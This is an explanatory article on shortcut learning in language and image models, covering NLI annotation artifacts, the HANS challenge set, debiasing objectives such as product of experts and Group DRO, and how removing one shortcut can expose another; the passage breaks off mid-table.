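# Does reducing shortcut reliance make language models more robust, or does it move the failure elsewhere?

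## What a shortcut is, and what counts as fixing it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to solve a task using a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of the task. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, and they call the feature that defines the task the core feature. For example, an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass they usually stand on is using a shortcut. It scores well on pictures that resemble its training data but fails on a cow at the beach. Language models use words and sentence patterns as shortcuts in the same way. Since the late 2010s, researchers have proposed many mitigation methods (also called debiasing) that push a model away from a shortcut by changing its data, its training, its weights or the way it runs. A model pushed away from one shortcut may rely on the core feature instead, or it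 may rely on another shortcut in the same data, which replaces one weakness with another.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorts new pictures with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the positions change, because it learned location instead of shape. Location, shape and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all give the right answer in training, so a test on similar pictures cannot show which of them the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a shortcut when it works on in-distribution data, drawn from the same source as the training data, but fails on out-of-distribution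 (OOD) data, drawn from a different source. They acknowledge that people, not the training data, decide which rule is intended.

### Natural language inference and its clues

Much of the research on shortcuts in language models uses a task called natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

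*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives an example that a model can get right without using grammar. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and a model can answer correctly just because every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. If the two people in the premise are swapped, it reads "The actor was paid by the judge". Every word of the hypothesis still appears in the premise, but the hypothesis no longer follows. A model that treats full overlap as a sign of entailment answers "entailment" both times and is right only the first time.

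Shortcuts of this kind get into NLI data largely through the way researchers collect it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI. About 2,500 crowd workers were shown photo captions, and for each caption a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 labeled pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used nearly the same procedure for MNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government documents. Both corpora are still in use, for example in *Lost in Inference* (2024), which evaluates large language models on them.

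Workers who have to invent sentences under time pressure fall into habits that correlate with the labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It classified 67.0% of SNLI correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the two MNLI test sets, even though a hypothesis should reveal almost nothing about the label without its premise. Always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check with a neural network on ten NLI datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six, reaching 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

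Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "never" and "nothing" go with contradiction, that generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" go with entailment, and that neutral hypotheses tend to add a purpose or a cause. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI are also longer. SNLI's instructions may have introduced some of these patterns, since their sample answers for a caption about two dogs in a field included "There are animals outdoors" and a sentence about puppies running to catch a stick. Even the most predictive single words are fairly rare, and the hypothesis-only scores come from many weak clues together. This makes it hard to find a single shortcut in a dataset and remove it.

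A clue in the data also does not prove that a given model uses it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports results for three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on MNLI questions with the premise deleted. Accuracy fell to about 35% for all three, the level expected from always choosing the most common label, while an older network still reached 45%. The paper takes this as a sign that the newer models do not exploit the clues. That seems too strong, because these models had learned the task from complete pairs and a missing premise is itself unfamiliar input. A model could default to one label when the premise is blank and still rely on "never" when the premise is there.

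### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) as a challenge set that a model relying on word overlap would fail. A challenge set is a test set built so that a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS covers three shortcuts, which they call heuristics: lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent. The second is a special case of the first, and the third is a special case of the second. They wrote thirty sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The heuristic gives the right answer (entailment) for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

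They then trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, had the highest MNLI accuracy of the four, at 84%.

| Heuristic | What it assumes | A pair on which it fails | MNLI training pairs for / against | BERT on HANS, heuristic right | BERT on HANS, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
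| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

Chance on each half of HANS is 50%, so BERT did far worse than guessing on the half where the heuristics mislead. Its accuracy over the whole set is about 55%, which is close to chance and hides the difference between the halves. Difficulty does not explain the result, since crowd workers scored 76% overall and did about equally well on both halves, and three linguists averaged 97%.

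The counts from MNLI explain much of this. Pairs that support the lexical overlap shortcut outnumber pairs that contradict it by about eight to one. Of the 261 contradicting pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. As McCoy and colleagues point out, a model can handle those 133 pairs by learning a second shortcut, that such a negation means contradiction, and still rely on overlap as before.

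These scores were published in 2019 and come from a model that is small by later standards. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which RoBERTa-base, a differently trained model of similar size, beat BERT-base on HANS by around 20% in accuracy. The survey also reports that larger versions of both models generalize better than smaller ones.

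### Three different tests under the name "OOD"

As Du and colleagues define it, a test is out-of-distribution whenever its joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from that of the training data:

$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$$

That covers almost anything. Bihani and Rayz (2024) complain in *Learning Shortcuts* that most earlier work judges mitigation by OOD accuracy without systematically describing which kinds of dataset it uses. Suppose someone trains a model on MNLI with a method meant to reduce its use of word overlap. At least three quite different tests could support a claim that the model is more robust.

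One is a targeted challenge set, which here means HANS. It reverses the very shortcut the method aims at.

Another is a challenge set for a different shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues provide one, the Hard subset, by keeping only the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. In these examples, clues in the hypothesis are misleading. One of the strongest NLI models of 2018 scored 93.4% on the remaining SNLI examples, called Easy, and 72.7% on the Hard ones.

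The last is a different dataset for the same task, such as SNLI for a model trained on MNLI. Williams and colleagues reported that ESIM, a leading NLI network of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI but 60.7% when trained on MNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) makes accuracy across datasets the explicit goal of mitigation.

Success on HANS is weak evidence of success on the other two tests, because many decision rules succeed on HANS. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to MNLI and retrained BERT, which then scored 100% on every part of HANS. To check whether it had memorized the templates, they repeated the training with some templates held back. BERT did well on several of the missing ones. But when the training data included passive premises that do not entail the hypothesis and left out passive premises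 that do, its accuracy on the latter fell from 100% to 0%. They suggest that BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, answering "non-entailment" to any passive premise. The gains from the full retraining were also uneven on another researcher's test of word overlap, which uses comparisons ("more nasty than"). On the pairs where overlap misleads, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

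If gains can be this uneven for the shortcut a method targets, there is even less reason to expect them for other shortcuts. HANS hypotheses are short, plain statements without "never" or "nobody", so a model could rely on those words twice as heavily after treatment without changing its HANS score.

Scores on another dataset are also hard to interpret, because several things change at once. SNLI and MNLI differ in vocabulary, topic and sentence length, so a low score may have nothing to do with shortcuts. A high score can mislead too, because datasets collected in the same way may share their shortcuts. Half of MNLI's genres appear only in the test data, yet ESIM scored 72.1% on them against 72.3% on the familiar genres, and the hypothesis-only classifier lost less than two points. The workers had kept the same habits when writing about the new topics. A test can also be too hard to be informative.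 In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset for the same task, RoBERTa scored about 43%, barely above a version of the model that never saw the premises.

Geirhos and colleagues say a good OOD test needs a clear shift from the training data, a well-defined intended solution, and enough difficulty that current models struggle. HANS met all three conditions in 2019. The conditions don't cover which shortcut the test reverses, though that matters most when judging a mitigation.

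### What can happen to a treated model

A model like BERT, after training on MNLI, does well in-distribution but scores far below chance on examples where the targeted shortcut predicts the wrong label. Mitigation could leave it in one of four conditions.

| Outcome | In-distribution test | Targeted challenge set | Challenge set for another shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The core feature takes over | Holds, or dips slightly | Rises well above chance | Holds or rises |
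| Another shortcut takes over | Holds, or dips slightly | Rises to chance or beyond | Falls |
| The model falls to chance | Falls sharply | Rises to chance | Moves to chance |
| Little changes | Holds | Stays far below chance | Holds |

Papers on mitigation most often report the targeted column, where three of the four entries can look like progress because the starting score is below chance. BERT got between 4% and 16% of the misleading HANS pairs right, so a method that stopped it using overlap and taught it nothing else would raise that figure to around 50%. The figure could go even higher, because McCoy and colleagues count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". A model guessing evenly among MNLI's three labels would therefore score 67% on the misleading half of HANS and 33% on the other half. Anyone quoting a HANS improvement should give both scores. A drop on the entailment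 half may also indicate overcorrection, where the model has begun to treat overlap as evidence against entailment. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which deals with models trained on human preferences, likewise distinguishes between successful mitigation, overcorrection and the substitution of one bias for another.

Researchers can usually identify a model that has fallen to chance by testing it on in-distribution data. It is harder to tell a model that has learned the task from one that has found another shortcut, a result known as displacement. The new shortcut still predicts the labels in-distribution, and it may also predict them on the targeted challenge set. Only the last column distinguishes the two cases, and researchers can fill it in only for shortcuts they have thought of. A mitigation can even create the new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting every contradiction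 containing "no" from the training data would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so it would then help predict those labels.

Artificial data can avoid this problem. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two known shortcuts in each of their datasets, aimed the mitigation at one of them, and kept a test set that contained neither, so that accuracy on it would measure the task directly. On their hardest tasks, this accuracy was close to chance both before and after mitigation, so the shortcut had been hiding the model's inability to do the task. Another check measures which evidence a model uses, separately from its overall accuracy. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of image classifiers with almost the same title as the HANS paper, compares accuracy on the object alone with accuracy on the shortcut alone.

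Real models mix several features, so these outcomes come in degrees and can occur together. A fall in the last column does not always mean the method failed. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) proves for a simplified linear model that mitigating one shortcut can widen the gap on another while the worst case improves. On examples where shortcut A misleads, shortcut B may happen to point to the right answer, and training the model not to rely on B removes that help. But the same training makes examples where both shortcuts mislead easier. The mitigation would therefore count as a failure if measured by accuracy on A's challenge set, but as a success if measured by worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy among groups of test examples defined by label and shortcut value).

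## How mitigation methods push a model away from a shortcut

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct labels more probable, usually by minimizing the average cross-entropy loss over the dataset. The loss on each example is $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Every example counts equally in the average, whether or not a shortcut solves it. Far more MNLI pairs support the overlap shortcut than contradict it, so a model can reduce its average loss a good deal just by learning the shortcut. Some mitigation methods edit or filter the data to change this. Most of the others keep the data and change the loss so that examples a shortcut solves have less influence.

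In 2019, three research groups published nearly the same method for pushing a model away from a shortcut. They trained a second, deliberately limited model on the shortcut alone, then used its predictions to decide how much each example should affect the main model.

### Building a bias model from a known shortcut

The limited model is called the bias model, and its design depends on the shortcut. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) captures clues in the hypothesis with a BERT classifier trained without the premise. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) captures word overlap with a simple classifier that uses hand-made features, such as the percentage of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Either way, someone has to know the shortcut well enough beforehand to turn it into input features.

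Deleting those features from the main model's input would be simpler, but the task often needs them. For example, the word "not" changes what a sentence means. As He and colleagues point out, the problem is the correlation between "not" and the contradiction label in the training data, so their method keeps the word and targets the correlation.

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) train the bias model first and then freeze it, as do He and colleagues. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) train the bias model and the main model together, but stop the bias model's loss from changing any parts the two models share. All three groups discard the bias model after training and use only the main model for predictions.

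### Reweighting and debiased focal loss

Let $b_c$ be the probability the bias model gives to the correct label. Example reweighting, which Clark and colleagues use as a baseline, multiplies the loss on each example by one minus that probability:

$$L = -(1-b_c)\log p_c$$

An example keeps a tenth of its weight when the bias model gives the correct answer a probability of $b_c = 0.9$, and nine tenths when the bias model gets it badly wrong, with $b_c = 0.1$.

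Debiased focal loss, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, raises the weight to a power:

$$L = -(1-b_c)^{\gamma}\log p_c$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\gamma = 1$ gives reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use $\gamma = 2$ throughout, which cuts the weight of the easy example above to 0.01 and the weight of the hard one to 0.81.

Both methods depend on the bias model being much more confident on some examples than on others. Clark and colleagues built a version of MNLI in which an added token usually ruled out one of the three labels but didn't show which of the other two was correct. The bias model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting did little.

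### Product of experts

A product of experts combines the predictions of the two models during training. It multiplies their probabilities label by label and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$\hat p_j = \frac{p_j\, b_j}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}$$

The loss is then $-\log \hat p_c$, the cross-entropy of the combined prediction. If the bias model is frozen, training updates only the main model's weights.

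The effect is easiest to see in the gradient on the correct label's logit, the raw score that the main model gives that label before the scores become probabilities. In ordinary training, the size of this gradient is $1-p_c$. Under product of experts it is $1-\hat p_c$. Suppose there are two labels, the main model is undecided at 0.5, and the bias model gives the correct label 0.9. The combined probability is

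$$\hat p_c = \frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.1} = 0.9$$

so the gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. If the bias model gives the correct label only 0.1, the combined probability is 0.1 and the gradient grows to 0.9. The same arithmetic for the other methods gives the following gradient sizes.

| Bias model's probability for the correct label | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Debiased focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | Product of experts |
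|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.9 |

These numbers also show why training doesn't push the main model to relearn the shortcut. Suppose ten training pairs have full word overlap, nine of them are entailments, and the bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 on all ten. In ordinary training, a main model that starts at 0.5 gets nine pushes of 0.5 toward entailment and one push of 0.5 away from it, so it learns that overlap means entailment. Under product of experts, it gets nine pushes of 0.1 toward entailment and one of 0.9 away from it. These cancel exactly, so a main model that used only overlap would stay at 0.5.

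Reweighting also balances in this case, since the nine pairs contribute 0.05 each and the exception contributes 0.45. Debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ does not, because the single exception outweighs the other nine pairs combined by nine to one. With this loss, a main model whose only input was overlap would overcorrect, settling at a probability of 0.1 for entailment. Real models receive much more information than overlap, so they would at most tend toward this overcorrection.

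Product of experts differs most clearly from reweighting when the main model already predicts the right answer. Suppose the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the bias model gives it 0.1. Ordinary training would produce a small gradient of 0.1, and reweighting would reduce it to 0.09. Under product of experts, the combined probability is only 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5 and training pushes the main model's probability higher to offset the bias model's error. He et al. describe this as fitting a residual, in which the two models' scores add up and the main model learns whatever the bias model's score leaves unexplained.

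If several shortcuts are known, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train a bias model for each and multiply all their predictions by the main model's. For debiased focal loss, they average the bias models' outputs instead.

### Learned-mixin

Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication with an assumption about the data. Split an example into the shortcut, $x^b$, and everything else, $x^{-b}$. If the two are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

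$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c\mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c\mid x^{b})}{p(c)}$$

The bias model supplies $p(c\mid x^b)$, and the main model should learn $p(c\mid x^{-b})$, the probability of the label given everything except the shortcut. Clark and colleagues drop $p(c)$ on MNLI because its three labels are equally common.

Real text often breaks the assumption, and Clark and colleagues built a dataset to show the effect. In 80% of the training examples, the hypothesis began with a token that matched the label nine times out of ten and ended with a "0". In the rest, the first token was random and the hypothesis ended with a "1". The bias model received only the first token. A final "1" indicated that the bias model was probably wrong, so the main model learned to subtract the bias model's expected answer from its own. When the main model ran alone on examples ending in "1", it gave the label suggested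 by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%.

Learned-mixin lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias model on each example:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big)$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $g(x)$ is a non-negative number computed from the main model's last hidden layer. Setting $g = 1$ gives product of experts. In the worked example with $b_c = 0.9$, setting $g = 2$ would shrink the gradient further, to about 0.01, and $g = 0$ would return it to 0.5. On the dataset just described, $g$ fell to zero where the first token was random and rose to about 1.9 elsewhere, and the subtraction disappeared.

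Learned-mixin can fail because the main model can also set $g$ to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself, which undoes the mitigation. Clark and colleagues saw this happen on some datasets. Their remedy, learned-mixin +H, keeps the bias model involved by adding a penalty when its scaled prediction is close to uniform. They chose the penalty's strength on the test set because they had no other data with a suitable shift, which they call an important caveat. In effect, using this version requires knowing both the shortcut and how the test data differ from the training data.

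### Confidence regularization

The methods described so far discourage the main model from using the shortcut by reducing the training signal from examples the shortcut solves. Utama and colleagues object in *Mind the Trade-off* that this also makes it harder for the model to learn anything else from those examples, which make up most of the data. Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps every example at full weight and changes the target the main model is trained to match.

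They first train a teacher, a model identical in design to the main one, in the ordinary way. If the teacher gives label $j$ the probability $t_j$, the new target for that label is

$$s_j = \frac{t_j^{\,1-b_c}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-b_c}}$$

and the main model trains on the loss $-\sum_j s_j \log p_j$. Suppose again that there are two labels and the teacher gives the correct one 0.95. If the bias model gives it 0.9, the target drops to about 0.57. If the bias model gives it only 0.1, the target stays at about 0.93. The main model therefore learns to be unsure where the shortcut would have been enough, but still learns which label is more likely.

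This method needs the same hand-built bias model as the others. It has no extra settings to tune, which Utama and colleagues consider an advantage because most challenge sets have no separate portion for tuning. The method depends heavily on the teacher, since the true label enters the main model's loss only through the teacher's output and $b_c$.

### When nobody has named the shortcut

All five objectives can also use a bias model that is not designed around a particular shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, call a bias unknown when the available information about its features is too imprecise to identify the affected examples. They replace the hand-built bias model with a copy of the main model trained on a small random sample (2,000 examples for MNLI).

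The idea came from an experiment in which Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI after adding a number to 30% of the examples. In most of those, the number indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT reached 100% accuracy on test examples where the number was right and fell to almost 0% where it was wrong. They concluded that a model that has seen little data relies mainly on easy surface features. Stopping training early was not enough to produce a useful bias model, because most of its predictions had a probability of about 0.4, barely above an even guess among three labels. When $b_c$ is so similar across examples, the bias model can't separate easy examples from hard ones. Training for several passes over a smaller sample produced the confident predictions they needed.

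Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limit the size of the bias model instead of its data. They train TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, on the full dataset and then use it as the bias model in a product of experts with the main model, BERT-base, which has 110 million. To see which shortcuts TinyBERT had learned, they sorted by hand 1,000 MNLI training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared five or more words. These are the two best-known NLI shortcuts, and TinyBERT learned them without either being specified in advance. It also seemed to link words such as "dull" and "boring" with contradiction, but Sanh and colleagues did not pursue this pattern.

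In practice, "unknown bias" means whatever a weak model learns easily, and some of that may be useful. TinyBERT classified 67% of MNLI's development examples correctly, and shortcuts are unlikely to explain all of that. He and colleagues argue that even a classifier given only the words in a sentence, without their order, is partly right for legitimate reasons, because the words narrow down what the sentence can mean. A product of experts doesn't separate these useful patterns from shortcuts, so it discourages the main model from learning either. When Sanh and colleagues used a larger bias model, with 41 million parameters, the main model's accuracy on MNLI fell to 28%, which is worse than guessing.

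Both groups therefore soften the method. Sanh and colleagues add an ordinary cross-entropy term to the loss, at 0.3 times the weight of the product-of-experts term. Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the bias model's predictions during training. They raise its probabilities to a power $\alpha$, which declines from 1 to a chosen minimum $a$, and then rescale them. If $a$ is 0, the bias model's predictions are uniform by the end and training is back to normal. They acknowledge that the main model may then learn the shortcut after all, and recommend keeping $a$ close to 1.

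Later work has combined these parts in other ways. *Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) starts with a model already trained on the task, keeps its weights fixed, and uses debiased focal loss with a weak bias model to learn which weights to switch off. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) looks for shortcuts at the level of single words. It measures how much each word contributes to a prediction and trains a bias model on only the top few. The more confident the bias model is about an example, the more often training masks those words, and an added loss term penalizes the main model for giving different answers with and without them. Li and colleagues mask words only some of the time because, as they acknowledge, a word that contributes a lot may be the right evidence, like "excellent" in a film review.

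### Methods that use group labels

Other methods divide the data into groups by label and shortcut value, the same groups used to measure worst-group accuracy, without using a separate bias model. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, split MNLI into six groups by pairing each of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. The smallest group, entailments with a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so it has little effect on an average over the whole set.

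Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $n_g$ for the size of group $g$ and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. Training keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At every step it multiplies the weight of the current example's group by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, rescales the weights to add up to one, and updates the model in proportion to $q_g$. Groups with high losses gain influence until the model improves on them.

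Group DRO minimizes the worst group's training loss, but a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly. That loss is then close to zero, so there is nothing left to minimize, even if the model still does badly on new examples from that group. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needs either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping, and that only early stopping helped for BERT on MNLI.

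Group DRO sometimes appears alongside methods for unknown shortcuts, but it needs more information than any method above: the shortcut's value for every single training example. Just Train Twice, from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, was designed to avoid that cost. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of steps, collects the training examples that model gets wrong into an error set $E$, and trains a new model with those examples counted $\lambda$ times:

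$$L = \lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i + \sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i$$

This amounts to reweighting with two weights, and the bias model is an undertrained model of the same kind. The first model's training has to stop early because a fully trained model might make no errors to collect.

Neither round of training uses group labels, but Liu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ and the stopping point by worst-group error on a small validation set that has them. They found those labels essential, so someone still has to identify the shortcut, though not until the settings are tuned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) write in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that virtually all methods in this literature tune their settings on group-labeled data.

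Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such data should train on it. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, first trains a network in the ordinary way, shortcuts included. It then replaces only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into label scores, with a new one fitted on a small dataset in which every group is equally common.

This can work only if the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested that by training an image classifier on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds always over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test pictures with mixed backgrounds but 94% with plain grey backgrounds, so the network could recognize the birds. The condition does not always hold. On their hardest artificial images, where a very simple shortcut always gave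 the right answer, they could not recover the core feature well. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, add that networks sometimes drop important information before the last layer, so they retrain on features from all layers instead.

| Method | What someone must supply about the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The five objectives with a hand-built bias model | Input features that capture it |
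| The same objectives with a weak bias model | Nothing directly, only a limit on the model's size or data |
| Just Train Twice | Its value for each example in a validation set |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Its value for each example in a small set used for retraining |
| Group DRO | Its value for every training example |

### What the objectives leave unspecified

None of these formulas contains a term for the core feature. They represent the shortcut as a probability, a group or membership in the error set, and the loss depends only on that and on whether the main model gets the label right. If the core feature and a second shortcut both give the right label on the examples the method weights most heavily, a model that uses either one has the same loss.

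In MNLI, a second shortcut, based on negation in the premise, solves about half of the pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut. A product of experts aimed at overlap enlarges the gradients on all the pairs that contradict it. On the half that negation solves, the main model can reduce its loss equally well by learning grammar or by learning the negation shortcut.

Utama and colleagues warn in *Mind the Trade-off* that models trained with earlier debiasing objectives may "become biased in some other ways". Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, note that the approach does not ensure that a model learns more robust features. Confidence regularization has the same problem. Where the bias model is confident and correct, the training target is nearly uniform and favors no feature. Elsewhere, the main model copies the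 teacher, including any other shortcuts the teacher uses.

Group labels have the same limitation. The balanced set in Deep Feature Reweighting is balanced only for the shortcut that defines the groups, although *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes it as "unaffected by spurious features". For example, an MNLI subset with equal numbers of negations under each label can still have far more word overlap between premise and hypothesis in its entailment examples than in the others.

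Weak bias models target a whole class of shortcuts instead of a single one, as Ravichander and colleagues observe, but that class includes only shortcuts the weak model can learn. If a shortcut is too subtle for a TinyBERT bias model but not for a BERT-base main model, the bias model's predictions don't reflect it, and the main model can learn it as it would in ordinary training.

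## Why removing one shortcut can expose another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that when a mitigation method targets one shortcut and ignores a second, the harm from the second often grows. They studied image classifiers because researchers can add two shortcuts to a picture and control exactly how often each one matches the correct label.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

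Each picture in the UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the extra object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two match independently, so neither matches the car in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

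Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on these pictures using several methods. Some used labels for the background, some for the object and some for both. The table gives in-distribution accuracy, then how many points it drops when one or both shortcuts mislead. Subsampling discards training pictures until every group is the same size.

| Method | Shortcut labels | In-distribution accuracy | Drop, only background misleads | Drop, only object misleads | Drop, both mislead |
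|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None in training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

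When given labels for only one shortcut, each method fixed that shortcut but did much worse on the other. The accuracy drop on pictures where both shortcuts mislead still shrank every time, so testing only on those pictures would have shown an improvement. Labels for both shortcuts helped with both, but subsampling then kept only about ten pictures per group, and its in-distribution accuracy fell to 71.1%.

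Methods that infer the shortcut from an undertrained model had the same problem. When the first model in Just Train Twice trained for one pass over the data, the background drop shrank to 8.1 points and the object drop grew to 13.3. With two passes, the background drop grew to 23.3 and the object drop shrank to 5.3. This seems to happen because networks learn the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass, an ordinary network's answers matched the background on 82.6% of validation pictures and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. How long the first model trains therefore affects which shortcut the second model learns to avoid.

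The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every validation picture and called the result ImageNet-W. On it, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. They then retrained only the last layer of such a network on pictures with altered textures. The retrained network relied less on texture, but the watermark's boost to carton accuracy grew from 30 points to 36, a difference of only three pictures because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class.

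Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each shortcut on pictures in which that shortcut has been altered, plus one on unaltered pictures. A small classifier estimates which alteration a test picture resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the three drops shrank to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with in-distribution accuracy at 96.7%. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for individual pictures, but someone must list all the shortcuts and know how to alter each one. It therefore doesn't protect against a shortcut missing from the list.

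### A linear model of the effect

The linear model in *Peel, Don't Whack* gives an exact condition for when removing one shortcut leads to more errors from another. The label is +1 or −1. Each input contains a core feature and several shortcuts, and every feature either agrees with the label or indicates the opposite one. For a given label, whether one feature agrees is independent of whether another does. The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features.

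Removing a shortcut here means training on edited examples in which its value is random, such as pictures with randomly chosen backgrounds. The paper calls a removed shortcut "covered". With unlimited data, logistic regression gives a covered shortcut zero weight. Every other feature contributes an amount called its salience, which depends only on the probability $u$ that it agrees with the label in training:

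$$s = \log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

A feature that is right half the time has a salience of 0, and one that is right 95% of the time has a salience of about 2.9.

A flip group consists of the test examples on which a particular set of shortcuts misleads, while the other shortcuts and the core feature point to the right label. Its margin is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{agree}}} s_j - \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{mislead}}} s_j$$

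and the model classifies the group correctly exactly when $M$ is above zero. Suppose the core has a salience of 1.0, shortcut A 1.5 and shortcut B 1.8. The margins are then:

| Which shortcuts mislead | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
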